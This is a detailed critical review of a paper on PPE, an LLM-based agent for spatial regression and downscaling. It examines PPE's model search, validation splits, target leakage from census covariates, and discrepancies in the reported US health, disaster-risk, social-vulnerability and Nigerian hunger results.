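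Gradient-boosted trees build a prediction from many small decision trees, each trained on the errors left by the earlier ones. Suppose a tract's true high-cholesterol rate is 35% and the model starts from the average, 30%. The first tree groups it with other tracts with a median age above 50, where rates are on average 4 points above the current prediction. With a learning rate of 0.1, the model adds a tenth of that, raising the prediction to 30.4%, and the next tree is trained on the remaining errors. PPE uses two implementations, XGBoost and Scikit-Learn's histogram-based version.

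Boosted trees can represent thresholds and combinations of inputs that a linear model misses, but they seldom predict values far outside the range of their training data. This is a weakness in downscaling, because hunger in the worst-hit district can be more extreme than any state's average.

The last kind is the multi-layer perceptron, a basic neural network. It passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums, with a non-linear step after each layer. PPE varies the layer sizes and the dropout rate, which is the share of units switched off at random during training to keep the network from depending too heavily on any one.

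For each kind of model, PPE tries different settings, one after another or in parallel, within fixed limits on complexity. Its list of supported models doesn't include random forests, but Ma and colleagues say it tried one in the Nigerian food test. Either the list is incomplete or the agent can use models that aren't on it.

To compare the candidates, PPE needs validation data, which it takes from the training set so that the test data stay untouched. It has three ways of doing this:

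- A random split trains on 80% of the rows and validates on the other 20%. It is quick, but neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so a validation tract may have near-copies of itself in the training data.
- A spatial group split holds back whole regions. It gives a better idea of how the model will do somewhere new.
- Three-fold cross-validation divides the rows into three parts and validates on each in turn, after training on the other two. It makes better use of small datasets, but it has the same problem with neighbours if the parts are random.

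The choice of how to split the data can change the score a lot, as it did when Agarwal and colleagues tested PDFM on whole states instead of counties. PPE's agent can use any of the three methods, but a random split is the most likely to lead to an overestimate of how well the model predicts a region with no data.

PPE reports four other measures alongside R². In the earlier example, three tracts have true rates of 25%, 30% and 35%, and predictions of 28%, 31% and 32%. The mean absolute error is 2.3 points. The root mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight, is 2.5 points. The mean absolute percentage error, which divides each error by the true value, is 8%. This measure is undefined when a true value is zero, as in a health zone with no new cases. The correlation is 0.96, far higher than the R² of 0.62, because bunching the predictions too closely around the average lowers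 R² but not the correlation.

### The overfitting guard, and the case of Nigeria

A model overfits when it learns patterns in its training data that don't hold elsewhere. To guard against this, PPE rates the risk as low, medium or high before training, based on the number of rows, the ratio of columns to rows, and whether the rows fall into geographical groups. At medium risk it limits the depth of the trees. At high risk it imposes strong regularisation and favours linear models. Ma and colleagues give no thresholds for the ratings.

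After training, PPE looks for signs of failure in the validation results, such as a negative R² or a large gap between training and validation scores (for example, 95% in training and 20% in validation). If it finds one, it discards the model, strengthens the regularisation and starts again. It can do this only once, to avoid an endless loop. This check can't detect target leakage, because leakage raises both scores.

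The Nigerian food test shows why counting rows isn't enough. The World Food Programme's survey data cover the 41 months from August 2022 to December 2025. With one figure per state per month, 30 states would supply 1,230 rows, or about three for each of the 394 embedding columns, which doesn't look alarming.

But the rows describe only 30 distinct places. A state's land and economy change little from month to month, so its embeddings are nearly the same in all 41 of its rows. The embedding columns outnumber the states 13 to 1, so a linear model with no penalty could use them to match each state's average hunger rate exactly, whatever those rates were. A random split would put other months from the same states in the training data, so the model could then score well just by identifying the state.

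Ma and colleagues avoided this by holding back one state at a time and training on the other 29. PPE's final model used gradient boosting and a short list of inputs: the time of year, a yearly trend, night lights and four measures of vegetation. Adding more signals lowered the score. Ma and colleagues write that PPE combined its data with both sets of embeddings in this test, but neither set is in the final list, as one would expect with so few states to learn from.

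PPE chose this combination because it had the highest R², 66.1%, and Ma and colleagues published that same score as their result. Chance usually inflates the best of several scores a little. Kapoor and Narayanan classify choosing inputs by their performance on test data as leakage. Ma and colleagues could have avoided this by setting aside some states until the search was over, though with only 30 they had few to spare.

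### Keeping the data out of the prompt

A table with 70,000 tracts and 400 columns contains 28 million numbers, far too many to put in an LLM's prompt. PPE's stages therefore pass data by reference. The LLM receives only a label for the table, which Ma and colleagues call an opaque handle, and passes it to a program that does the calculation. This also prevents the LLM from miscopying figures between steps.

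The model-building agent receives handles for the training and test tables but may not fetch new data or alter the data it has. This makes it harder for a late change to introduce leakage, but it also means the agent can't look for a better source if it finds a faulty column.

The LLM calls behind the Feature Gate also run at a temperature of zero, so the same covariate is more likely to get the same verdict each time, though that verdict can still be wrong.

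### Weeks or minutes?

Ma and colleagues give timings for only one run, on the Ebola task, to set against the claim that PPE turns weeks of work into minutes:

| Session | Work | Steps | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Setting up and reproducing the baseline | 195 | 15.8 |
| 2 | Preparing the inputs and speeding up the program | 348 | 23.8 |
| 3 | Ablations and searching for the best settings | 250 | 15.6 |
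| Total | | 793 | 55.2 |

The run took about four seconds a step, much faster than a person could work, and its total of 55 minutes fits the claim of "minutes". But it is weak evidence for the comparison with weeks, because Ma and colleagues didn't time specialists on the same task. They also don't explain why the run took three sessions, who started each one, or how long passed between them.

Much of the slow work was also done before the timing began. Other researchers had already collected the case counts, population figures and travel estimates behind the baseline, and the first session began by reproducing their model. None of the three descriptions includes a search for data, which Pasumarthi and Shetty say takes specialists so long.

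The example prompts show what people still contributed. The Ebola prompt lists three training dates and five evaluation dates, limits the test to uninfected zones, sets the horizon at one week and names Recall@10 as the score. Its definition of Recall@10 is slightly wrong, describing it as the number of the top ten zones that become infected. If four zones become infected and three of them were in the top ten, that definition gives three out of ten, but the recall is three out of four.

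One prompt for the Social Vulnerability Index gives the full formula for the index's socioeconomic part, including how to rank each component and handle ties. The Feature Gate can use this formula to identify the components it must exclude, but the user has to know the formula or look it up. The disaster-risk prompt asks for an ablation, which a newcomer might not think to request.

Other prompts are written much less carefully. The Nigerian one specifies estimates at "the LGA level (1km² hex grids)", but local government areas (LGAs) are administrative districts, not one-kilometre hexagons. PPE had to use one or the other, and it produced estimates for LGAs.

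Users must also supply the known values that PPE learns from. In Nigeria, the World Food Programme needed more than three years of household surveys to collect them.

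## How well does it predict health, disaster risk and social vulnerability in the United States?

US agencies publish figures on health, disaster risk and social vulnerability for nearly every part of the country, so the US is a convenient place to test spatial regression. Ma and colleagues tested PPE on all three. It beat its baseline by 16.8 percentage points on health, by about 5 on disaster risk, and by 5.9 or 7.6 on social vulnerability, depending on which of two published baseline figures is correct. How much we can conclude about PPE from those margins depends largely on what data the baseline models had.

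### Where the baselines come from

The baselines for health and disaster risk are the October 2025 results of Bell and colleagues. Their model used only embeddings, with no direct figures for income, age or housing. They aimed to show that PDFM and AlphaEarth predict better together than separately.

Bell and colleagues calculated a PDFM embedding for each census tract by averaging the embeddings of the postcodes that overlap it, weighted by the share of the tract's land in each. A tract with three-quarters of its land in one postcode and a quarter in another gets 0.75 times the first postcode's embedding plus 0.25 times the second's. Tracts wholly inside the same postcode get identical embeddings, even if one is rich and another poor.

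For each of AlphaEarth's 64 numbers, they divided the values into ten ranges and recorded how a tract's 10-metre squares were spread across them, which gave 640 columns. Unlike a plain average, this keeps some information about how much the squares within a tract differ.

They then trained gradient-boosted trees with one fixed group of settings for all the targets. (This is hard to reconcile with the need for tuning that they list among their limitations.)

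Ma and colleagues call this a "manual expert pipeline". People built it by hand, but an expert who wanted only the best prediction of cholesterol rates would probably have added census statistics and tuned the model. Bell and colleagues were testing the embeddings, so they had no reason to do either.

### Health

The health test covers 21 indicators from PLACES, a CDC dataset with estimates for the country's roughly 84,000 census tracts. Some are diseases, such as diabetes, stroke and asthma. Others measure habits, such as smoking and binge drinking, or use of health care, such as dental visits and annual check-ups. The 2024 release of PLACES had 52 measures, according to *Social and Behavioral Factors Associated With Diabetes in Southern California*.

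The published rates are model estimates. As *Population Estimates and Hypertension and Diabetes Prevalence* explains, the CDC starts from a survey that asks people whether a health professional has ever told them they have a condition such as diabetes. It then combines the answers with census data to estimate a rate for each tract. This may give an advantage to any model that has similar census data.

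The table shows the mean R² across the 21 indicators.

| Inputs | October 2025 model | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEarth | 42% | Not reported |
| PDFM | 56% | 59.7% |
| PDFM and AlphaEarth | 60% (the baseline) | 61.8% |
| PDFM, AlphaEarth and Data Commons covariates | Not tested | 76.8% |

PPE led the baseline by 1.8 points when it used the same two sources of embeddings, and by 16.8 points when it also used covariates from Data Commons. The 1.8-point lead could come from PPE's search for a better model, or from differences in how the two teams prepared the embeddings.

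Ma and colleagues mistakenly describe the overall result as "a 23 percentage point improvement". The increase from 60.0 to 76.8 is 16.8 percentage points, or 28% in relative terms.

Raising R² from 60% to 76.8% cuts the typical error (the root mean squared error) by about a quarter, from 0.63 to 0.48 times the standard deviation of the target. If high-cholesterol rates had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across tracts, the typical error would fall from about 3.2 points to 2.4.

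The large improvement from census-style covariates is unsurprising. Many of these conditions become more common with age, and PDFM has no data on age. It reflects the difference between a retirement community and a student district only indirectly, through what people search for and which places they visit. A median age column provides this information directly. Data Commons also has separate figures for each tract, whereas the baseline's PDFM numbers came from postcodes.

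Ma and colleagues report no health score for the covariates alone, which is a more surprising gap in the results. They conclude that covariates and embeddings together beat either one "across all benchmarks", but for health they compare the combination only with the embeddings. If the covariates alone had scored 76%, the embeddings would have added almost nothing.

The paper also reports only the mean for this test, so readers can't tell which indicators improved. In the October 2025 results, the scores ranged from 0.46 for chronic kidney disease to 0.71 for annual check-ups. High cholesterol is the example in PPE's published prompt, but the paper doesn't give its score.

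### Disaster risk

FEMA's National Risk Index combines a community's expected annual losses from natural hazards, its social vulnerability, and its resilience, or capacity to recover. The test has 20 targets: the overall risk score, those three components, and 16 risks from particular hazards, such as hail or landslides. Ma and colleagues call the targets county-level in their main text and tract-level in their appendix, while Bell and colleagues used tracts.

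Ma and colleagues tested PPE in two stages. In the first, it could use PDFM, AlphaEarth or both, and could add a set of 18 Data Commons statistics, such as the number of households below the poverty line. In the second, it could also search for other covariates. The table gives the mean R² at each stage.

| Category | Targets | Baseline | PPE with embeddings and optional statistics | PPE with its own data search |
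|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and composite | 4 | 61.1% | 66.9% | 69.4% |
| Atmosphere and climate | 10 | 64.6% | 64.3% | 68.3% |
| Geophysical and water-related | 6 | 51.1% | 51.7% | 56.2% |
| All | 20 | 59.9% | 61.1% | 64.9% |

The middle stage comes close to isolating the effect of the model search, because PPE used the 18 statistics for only five targets (the four socioeconomic ones and avalanche risk). For the other 15, it used embeddings, as the baseline did, and averaged 62.3%, compared with the baseline's 62.6%. Searching through several kinds of model therefore did no better on those targets than using boosted trees with fixed settings. Ma and colleagues attribute PPE's advantage to the combination of better data and better models, but here the data seem to account for nearly all of it.

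Most of the gain at this stage came from one target, social vulnerability, whose score rose from 48.2% to 67.6%. Ma and colleagues describe this as a gain of 40%, which is relative to the starting score. The rise of 19 percentage points accounts for about 1.0 of the 1.2 points by which the overall mean rose. Several of the 18 statistics, including poverty and households without a car, are close to what a social vulnerability score measures.

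Once PPE could search for its own covariates, the scores for individual hazards moved a long way, in both directions:

| Target | Baseline | PPE with its own data search |
|---|---|---|
| Avalanche | 14.7% | 68.8% |
| Hail | 59.5% | 86.6% |
| Drought | 67.0% | 87.1% |
| Landslide | 56.1% | 75.5% |
| Tornado | 75.4% | 91.7% |
| Riverine flooding | 29.3% | 31.4% |
| Strong wind | 73.4% | 68.9% |
| Hurricane | 82.7% | 77.3% |
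| Earthquake | 86.1% | 79.9% |

PPE scored above the baseline on 15 of the 20 targets and below it on five. The other two on which it scored lower were heat waves and resilience. The paper's tables put PPE's scores in bold on every row, including those where it scored below the baseline, so the bold type doesn't mark the better score.

The losses are odd because, as Ma and colleagues describe the procedure, the data search was supposed to add to the options from which PPE chose the best for each target. For earthquakes, PPE already had a model that scored 86.1% but ended up with one that scored 79.9%. The confidence intervals for the two scores are far apart, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Keeping the better of PPE's two results for every target would have raised the average by about a point.

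The individual scores also matter more than the average to anyone concerned with a particular hazard. For river flooding, the model accounts for less than a third of the variation in risk.

### The disaster figures that don't add up

For the last stage, the averages Ma and colleagues report in their summary don't all match the scores for individual targets in their appendix. The 20 individual scores average 70.2%, but the summary table gives 64.9%. The atmospheric scores average 74.2% instead of the reported 68.3%, and the geophysical scores average 63.9% instead of 56.2%. The four socioeconomic scores do average 69.4%, as reported. The overall means for the baseline and the middle stage also match the summary table.

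PPE's lead over the baseline is therefore 5 points according to the summary and 10 according to the appendix. The abstract and the blog post use the lower figure. If the appendix is right, avalanche risk alone contributes 2.7 of the 10 points.

The avalanche result is also strange because its 95% confidence interval narrowed so much. In the middle stage, the interval ran from 5.7% to 29.5%, a wide range that one might expect for a hazard that affects few places. In the last stage, it runs from 67.7% to 69.9%, less than a tenth as wide. Better inputs can make a score more certain, but this much narrowing would be remarkable if the test tracts were the same.

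The same tables contain the mismatched covariates, such as minimum temperature for earthquake risk. They also list drought indices for lightning, lightning strike density for winter weather, high-wind frequency for drought, and burnable vegetation for hurricanes. Readers can't tell from the lists as printed why the score for any particular hazard rose or fell.

The accounts of the baseline also contain a smaller discrepancy. Efron and Barrington wrote in their announcement that combining the two sets of embeddings raised R² by 25% for tornado risk and 17% for riverine flooding, compared with using either set alone. In the table that Bell and colleagues published, R² for tornado risk rises from 0.73 with AlphaEarth alone to 0.75 with both, or about 3%, and R² for riverine flooding rises from 0.26 to 0.29, or about 12%. PPE's baseline matches the table, so the discrepancy doesn't change the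 comparison.

### Social vulnerability

The third test uses the CDC's Social Vulnerability Index for about 3,000 counties. Ma and colleagues describe their results as averages over five themes. The index has only four themes, so the fifth is presumably the overall score.

Bell and colleagues didn't run this test, so Ma and colleagues produced the baseline themselves. To be consistent with the other two benchmarks, they considered only embeddings, and they used the best result from any single set. Their text gives this as 58.6%, from PDFM, and Pasumarthi and Shetty use the same figure, but the results table gives 60.3%, labelled only "Foundation Model Signals". The score for covariates alone is 51.6% in the text and 50.2% in the table. The text also says that the winning model included AlphaEarth, while the table lists only covariates and PDFM.

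PPE scored 66.2% in both places, with a 95% confidence interval of 61.6% to 70.4%. The baseline scored 60.3%, with an overlapping interval of 55.2% to 64.9%. The intervals are much wider than in the health test because there are far fewer counties than tracts.

Overlapping intervals don't prove that the two models are equally good. Both models presumably predicted the same counties, and a county that is hard for one is likely to be hard for the other. A better comparison would draw a random sample of the test counties, calculate the difference between the two models' scores, and repeat this many times. If PPE did better in nearly every sample, its lead would be convincing even though the separate intervals overlap. Ma and colleagues don't report an interval for the difference.

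The improvement is modest. The target is a percentile rank, so its values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.29. An R² of 66.2% therefore corresponds to a typical error of about 17 percentile points, compared with 18 or 19 for the baseline, depending on which baseline figure is correct.

In this test, covariates alone scored about 50%, embeddings alone about 60%, and the two together 66.2%. The other two tests lack this comparison, so this one is the best evidence from the United States that the two kinds of input contain different information.

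### What a fairer comparison would look like

A fairer test would change one thing at a time: the data, the way of choosing them, or the search for a model.

The easiest step would be to fill the empty cell in the health table by training the October 2025 model, with its fixed settings, on the embeddings and the same Data Commons covariates that PPE used. If it scored 75%, PPE's model search would add less than two points. A similar test could use ordinary AutoML (automated machine learning) software, which tries many models and settings on an already prepared table. PPE is supposed to improve on such software by finding the data itself, so this test would measure how much accuracy PPE gains or loses when both use the same data.

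Other researchers have already made similar comparisons. *Geographically Weighted Surrogate Models for Rapid Small-Area Chronic Disease Estimation* (2026) trained random forest and XGBoost models on CDC county figures for ten conditions, including high cholesterol, and compared them with ordinary linear regression. *Planetary Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) compared embeddings with standard socioeconomic covariates for estimating deaths from cardiovascular disease in US counties.

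Testing PPE's choice of data is harder because it requires human analysts for comparison. Ma and colleagues could give several analysts the embeddings, access to Data Commons and a day to work, then score their models on the same held-back tracts as PPE's. An analyst who thought to add age, income and education might well get most of the 15 points. PPE would then save time rather than improve accuracy, which could still help a health department with no analyst to spare.

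## Could the inputs in the US tests have contained the answers?

The CDC and FEMA calculate all the targets in the US tests, partly from census data, rather than measuring them directly. PPE's covariates also include census data, so a model can score well by reconstructing part of an agency's formula, without learning anything new about health or disasters. This almost certainly happened with FEMA's social vulnerability score. It may also have happened with the health indicators, but Ma and colleagues published too little to be sure.

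### How the CDC estimates a tract's health

To estimate the rates in PLACES, CDC staff use a method called multilevel regression and poststratification, which has two steps.

The CDC first fits a model to answers from a national telephone survey, the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System. The model estimates the probability that a person has a condition from their age, sex, race or ethnicity, and education, and from the poverty rate in their county, with adjustments for the county and state. The CDC then applies these probabilities to census counts of the people in each block, and adds up the results for the blocks in each tract. The counts cover 208 groups, one for each combination of 13 age bands, two sexes and eight racial or ethnic categories (Greenlund, Lu and colleagues, *PLACES*, 2022).

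Suppose, for simplicity, that the model uses only age, and gives adults under 45 a 15% chance of high cholesterol, those aged 45 to 64 a 35% chance, and those 65 and over a 50% chance. A tract where these groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of adults gets an estimated rate of 28%. A retirement community where they make up 10%, 20% and 70% gets 43.5%. These estimates don't require the survey to have reached anyone in either tract.

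Two tracts in the same county share the county's poverty rate and both adjustments, so their estimates can differ only because their populations differ. A model given each tract's age and racial make-up therefore has most of the information the CDC used to distinguish them.

The CDC's *Using the Data* advises caution when interpreting any regression that combines PLACES estimates with the demographics of the same areas. Greenlund and colleagues give similar advice, because the estimates and the demographics may contain some of the same information. *Constructing Within-City Neighborhood Health Rankings in Philadelphia* warns of spurious associations with age, sex, race and poverty. None of the three rules out such models. However, a high R² shows only that a model can reproduce the CDC's estimates.

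Those estimates can differ from real disease rates. The CDC notes that its model can't include the effects of local programmes. If a campaign has cut smoking in a city, PLACES still gives roughly the rate expected from the city's population, and a model trained on PLACES learns to predict that expected rate.

### What PPE could have used to predict it

For the health test, Ma and colleagues say only that PPE added "Data Commons Covariates" to the embeddings. Elsewhere they list the main kinds of data that Data Commons offers. The Feature Gate's first two rules exclude parts of the target's formula and data from the same survey or model. A strict application would give these results:

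- **Chronic disease rates:** reject. If they come from PLACES, the same survey and method produced them. The rate of high blood pressure would be another weighted sum over the same 208 groups.
- **Age and gender distributions:** reject, because they are ingredients of the estimate.
- **Poverty rates:** reject. The CDC takes its county poverty rates from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey (ACS), which also supplies the rates for tracts.
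- **Household income:** reject. It isn't in the CDC's model, but it comes from the ACS too.
- **Population density:** keep. The target is a percentage, and the CDC's model doesn't use density.

A gate this strict would have left little in Data Commons that could raise the mean R² by 15 points, to 76.8%, so some census demographics probably got through. But 76.8% seems too low for the inputs to have included other PLACES rates, which would be the worst kind of leakage. With those rates, PPE would probably have scored above 90%.

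The most likely explanation is that PPE used some census statistics, such as age or income, but no other PLACES rates. Ma and colleagues could confirm or refute this by publishing the list of covariates.

### The recipe for social vulnerability

The Social Vulnerability Index has a simpler recipe, and all its ingredients come from the ACS. The CDC produces the index with the Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR). In the 2022 version, CDC/ATSDR use 16 variables in four themes:

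- **Socioeconomic status:** income below 150% of the poverty line, unemployment, high housing costs, no high-school diploma, and no health insurance.
- **Household characteristics:** people aged 65 and over, people aged 17 and under, disability, single parents, and limited English.
- **Racial and ethnic minority status:** the share of residents who belong to a minority.
- **Housing and transport:** buildings with ten or more homes, mobile homes, crowding, no vehicle, and group quarters such as nursing homes.

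They convert each percentage to a percentile rank between 0 and 1, add the ranks within each theme, and rank the areas again by the total. A county with ranks of 0.8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9 on the five socioeconomic variables has a total of 3.5. If 90% of counties have a lower total, its score for that theme is 0.9. They add the four theme totals and rank the areas again to get the overall score. Anyone who has the 16 columns can calculate the index exactly.

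This makes PPE's county-level test of the index a useful check on the Feature Gate. The covariates alone gave an R² of only about 50%. If they had included all 16 variables, R² should have been close to 100%, so most of the variables were evidently left out.

A few such inputs may still have been included, because PPE's prompts don't describe the index correctly. One prompt that Ma and colleagues print gives a formula for the socioeconomic theme that uses income per person instead of housing costs. Another gives poverty, unemployment, income and education as examples of the theme's indicators. An agent that relied on either prompt would have had no reason to reject housing costs as an input.

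### FEMA uses the same index

FEMA's social vulnerability score is a tract's national percentile on the CDC index. FEMA adopted the index as its source in version 1.19, according to its *Version 1.19 Change Summary*. FEMA's *National Risk Index Technical Documentation* (2023) lists the same 16 variables as those above. Ma and colleagues cite this documentation, so they presumably used the version it describes.

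PPE's R² for this target was 67.6% using 18 Data Commons statistics, compared with 48.2% for the baseline. The table lists those 18 statistics next to the index's own variables.

| PPE's covariate | Closest variable in the index | Verdict under the first two rules |
|---|---|---|
| People below the poverty line | People below 150% of the poverty line | Reject: direct proxy |
| Householders aged 65 or over | People aged 65 and over | Reject: direct proxy |
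| Single-mother households | Single-parent households | Reject: part of the variable |
| Households with limited English | People who speak little English | Reject: direct proxy |
| Households without a vehicle | Households without a vehicle | Reject: same variable |
| Households on food stamps; six income brackets | None, but closely related to poverty | Reject: same survey |
| No computer; no internet access | None | Reject: same survey |
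| Homes built before 1939 | None | Reject: same survey |
| Numbers of people, households and homes | None, but needed to turn counts into percentages | Reject: same survey |

The first five fail the first rule. All 18 fail the second if Data Commons took them from the ACS, the usual source of such figures for tracts. The case closely resembles Ma and colleagues' example for the second rule, a climate vulnerability score. They also give the number of housing units, one of the 18, as an example of a count that the rule forbids.

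It isn't clear why the gate didn't remove these. It needs a definition of the target, and the FEMA prompt doesn't include one. Ma and colleagues may also have supplied the 18 statistics as a fixed set without running the gate on them. But when PPE searched for its own covariates, its list for this target included older householders and single-mother households.

The leakage was only partial, because 11 of the index's 16 variables have no direct counterpart among PPE's covariates. This explains why the score stayed well below 100%. But anyone who has the ACS figures on poverty and vehicles for a tract can usually get the other variables from the same survey and calculate the index. The 19-point gain is therefore poor evidence that PPE can predict vulnerability where it is unknown. Without this target, PPE's overall lead in the FEMA test would fall from 5.0 points to about 4.2, based on the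 averages in the paper's summary.

### Leakage in the other disaster scores

Social vulnerability also affects FEMA's other risk scores. FEMA calculates risk as

Risk = expected annual loss × f(social vulnerability ÷ community resilience)

where f converts the ratio to a number between 0.5 and 2. For each hazard, the expected annual loss is itself a product:

Expected annual loss = exposure × yearly frequency × historic loss ratio

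Exposure is the value of the buildings, people and crops at risk, and the historic loss ratio is the share of that value that such events have typically destroyed. FEMA converts deaths and injuries to dollars, counting each death as $11.6 million.

The gate's first rule prohibits using any factor in these formulas as a covariate. Yet the variables that PPE found for the hazard scores include "CDC Social Deprivation Indices" and "Multi-hazard loss exposure counts", both listed for ice storms. The first sounds like a measure of social vulnerability and the second like a measure of exposure. The paper's lists may be next to the wrong hazards, but the problem would remain, because FEMA uses both factors to calculate every hazard's risk score.

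PPE also found measures of how often hail, high winds and lightning occur. If it used lightning frequency to predict lightning risk, it had a close substitute for one of the three factors in the expected loss. Some of the largest gains in the FEMA test, such as the one for hail, could therefore come partly from leakage, but the published lists are too unreliable to show how much.

### Why neighbouring tracts make a test easier

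Even if no input leaks the answers, a model can also get a misleadingly high score when the test places are very close to the training places, because nearby places tend to be alike (spatial autocorrelation).

Suppose ten tracts lie along a road out of a city, with high-cholesterol rates of 22, 24, 25, 27, 28, 30, 31, 33, 34 and 36%. If a researcher hides the third and eighth rates and estimates each by averaging the tracts on either side, the results are 25.5% and 32.5%, each half a point off. If the researcher hides the last two rates instead, the nearest known rate is 33%, which is 1 point off for one tract and 3 for the other. The method looks very accurate in the first test, although the only health information it uses is the neighbours' rates.

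Ma and colleagues describe a random 80:20 split of about 84,000 tracts for the health and disaster tests. In a split like that, a test tract with six neighbours has, on average, about five of them in the training data.

Values shared across a county make the problem worse. FEMA takes its resilience score from an index that exists only for counties, and copies each county's score to all its tracts. In a county with 20 tracts, about 16 would be in the training data with the same score as the four test tracts. The CDC's health estimates for tracts in the same county also use the same poverty rate and county adjustment.

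### Which split did PPE use?

The split may not have been quite as Ma and colleagues describe it. They say it matches the settings of Bell and colleagues, who held back all the tracts in a fifth of the counties, so no test tract shared a county with a training tract.

The resilience results suggest that PPE's test also kept counties whole. If Ma and colleagues had assigned tracts to training and test individually, a model could have worked out a test tract's county from its embeddings and repeated the resilience score of that county's training tracts. PPE should then have done far better than the baseline, but it scored 73.6% before its own data search, and the baseline scored 74.0%.

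If the two splits differed, PPE had an easier test than its baseline. Its 1.8-point lead on health with embeddings alone would then mean very little, and part of the 16.8-point lead would come from the split.

Not splitting any county between the training and test data helps, but most of the counties around a test county are still in the training data. When Agarwal and colleagues held back whole states instead, PDFM's mean R² on health fell by 0.15. Ma and colleagues report no such test for PPE.

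A comparison can be unfair even when both models use the same split, because one may be better able to use data from neighbouring tracts. PPE's data search added map coordinates to the inputs for several hazards, including cold waves and winter weather. Coordinates help a model estimate a tract's value from those of nearby tracts, and the baseline didn't have them.

### When a random split is the right test

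The test should resemble the gaps that the user wants to fill, so a harder split isn't always better. FEMA, for example, found 791 tracts with no social vulnerability score and filled most of them with values based on neighbouring tracts. For scattered gaps surrounded by known values, a random split realistically estimates a model's accuracy, and holding back whole states would make the model look worse than it is.

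Other gaps cover whole regions. The CDC's 2025 estimates of health-related social needs exist for only 39 states and the District of Columbia. Anyone who wants to predict them for the other 11 states needs to know how accurate a model is in a state for which it was given no values.

Ma and colleagues have reasonable grounds for their choice. Spatial regression is meant to fill gaps, and following the earlier study's settings should make the scores comparable. PPE can also hold back whole regions when it chooses between models, but this doesn't make the final test harder.

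### Which comparisons hold up

Leakage is least likely in the comparisons that use only embeddings, because neither model had any census columns. PPE shows almost no advantage in those comparisons.

Its lead on the county-level Social Vulnerability Index probably holds up too, since the covariates clearly didn't contain the whole answer. The gain on FEMA's version of the index doesn't hold up. The 16.8-point lead on health and the large gains for individual hazards could be genuine or could come from leakage, and the published evidence isn't enough to tell which.

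Testing PPE on rates that someone has measured directly would be better than removing the census covariates and running the health test again. Age and income would then be legitimate covariates, because nobody would have used them to calculate the answers. Removing the covariates from the current test wouldn't settle the question. Age affects cholesterol, so a drop in the score could mean that PPE had lost either leaked information or a useful predictor.

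Greenlund and colleagues acknowledge that such data are scarce for areas smaller than counties, but the CDC has checked its own model against direct survey results for counties and cities. Ma and colleagues could check PPE and the embedding-only baseline the same way, training both on the same counties and testing them first on scattered counties and then on whole states. They could also compare the CDC's published estimates with the survey results, to see whether PPE comes closer to those results than the CDC model whose estimates it was trained on.

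## Can it map hunger and vulnerability more finely than the data it learned from?

Ma and colleagues tested downscaling on hunger, from Nigerian states to local government areas (LGAs), and on social vulnerability, from US counties to ZIP codes. PPE beat its baseline in both tests, but the Nigerian result is weaker than its headline R² of 66.1% suggests, because that figure measures how well PPE predicts whole states. Its local estimates were off by 10 percentage points on average, and the reference figures were also estimates.

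### Why a pattern between states can fail within them

Suppose three states have an average brightness at night of 2, 4 and 6 on some scale, and hunger rates of 50%, 40% and 30%. The formula

hunger rate = 60 − 5 × brightness

fits all three exactly. Now suppose each state consists of two districts with equal populations. One is rural, and the other has a brightly lit town where people who fled violence have settled and food is short.

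| State | District | Brightness | True hunger rate | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rural | 1 | 45% | 55% |
| A | Town | 3 | 55% | 45% |
| B | Rural | 3 | 35% | 45% |
| B | Town | 5 | 45% | 35% |
| C | Rural | 5 | 25% | 35% |
| C | Town | 7 | 35% | 25% |

Every district prediction is 10 points off, and in each state the less hungry district is predicted to be the hungrier one. R² is 100% for the states and −9% for the districts. The two predictions in each state average out to the correct state figure, so checking them against state surveys would not reveal the errors.

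Statisticians call this mistake the ecological fallacy, which means drawing conclusions about individuals or small areas from data on the larger groups they belong to. Ma and colleagues present downscaling as a way to "overcome the ecological fallacy". They use the term for treating every part of a region as if it were average, which gives an empty forest the same priority as a busy transport hub. Inputs that vary locally help with that problem, but they don't prevent the error in the table, because the model still learns only from state averages.

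### How the World Food Programme measures hunger

The target in Nigeria is the share of households with insufficient food consumption. To measure it, interviewers for the World Food Programme (WFP) ask how many days out of the last seven most of the household ate each of eight kinds of food. They multiply each answer by a weight for nutritional value and add the results. WFP's *Food Consumption Score & Food Consumption Score Nutritional Analysis Guidance Note* (2024) sets the weights at 4 for dairy and for meat, fish and eggs, 3 for pulses, 2 for staples such as rice or cassava, 1 for vegetables and for fruit, and 0.5 for oil and for sugar.

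A household that ate staples, oil and sugar every day, vegetables on five days, beans on three and meat on one would score 14 + 3.5 + 3.5 + 5 + 9 + 4 = 39.

Households fall into three food consumption groups based on their score: poor (21 or below), borderline (above 21 and up to 35) and acceptable (above 35). Where people eat oil and sugar almost every day, WFP raises both cut-offs by 7, because those foods can add 7 points to the score with little nutritional benefit. The household above is acceptable on the standard cut-offs but borderline on the raised ones. Ma and colleagues count both poor and borderline households as having insufficient food, but don't say which cut-offs they used.

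WFP's *Food Consumption Score* (2026), a page in its monitoring handbook, notes that the score also doesn't show how a household divides its food or whether it can keep eating as well in future. AGRHYMET (2025), a West African centre that monitors food security, reported that many Nigerian households had kept an acceptable score only by eating smaller portions or fewer good-quality meals.

Surveys rarely produce local figures because doing so would take too many interviews. For monitoring its own programmes, WFP recommends surveying about 270 households per group, which gives a margin of error of 5 points at 90% confidence. At that rate, a survey would need 8,100 interviews per round to cover 30 states and about 209,000 to cover Nigeria's 774 local government areas.

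### The local "ground truth" is an estimate too

WFP's surveys are representative for states but not for LGAs, so Ma and colleagues had no direct figures to check PPE's local predictions against. They estimated the rates in 581 LGAs with multilevel regression and poststratification, the method the CDC uses for its health estimates.

Here the method combines a modelled risk of hunger for each kind of household with the number of such households in each local government area (LGA). Ma and colleagues cite a 2004 paper in which David Park, Andrew Gelman and Joseph Bafumi used the method to estimate opinion in US states from national polls.

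"Multilevel" refers to the way the model treats places with few interviews. In simplified form, the estimate for an LGA is

w × (rate among the households interviewed there) + (1 − w) × (rate predicted from other places)

where w = n ÷ (n + k). Here n is the number of interviews, and k is larger when households within an area differ a lot or when areas differ little from their predicted rates. Take k = 20, and an LGA where 80% of the households interviewed had too little food but the model predicted 40%. With only 5 interviews, w is 0.2 and the estimate is 48%. With 80 interviews, w is 0.8 and the estimate is 72%.

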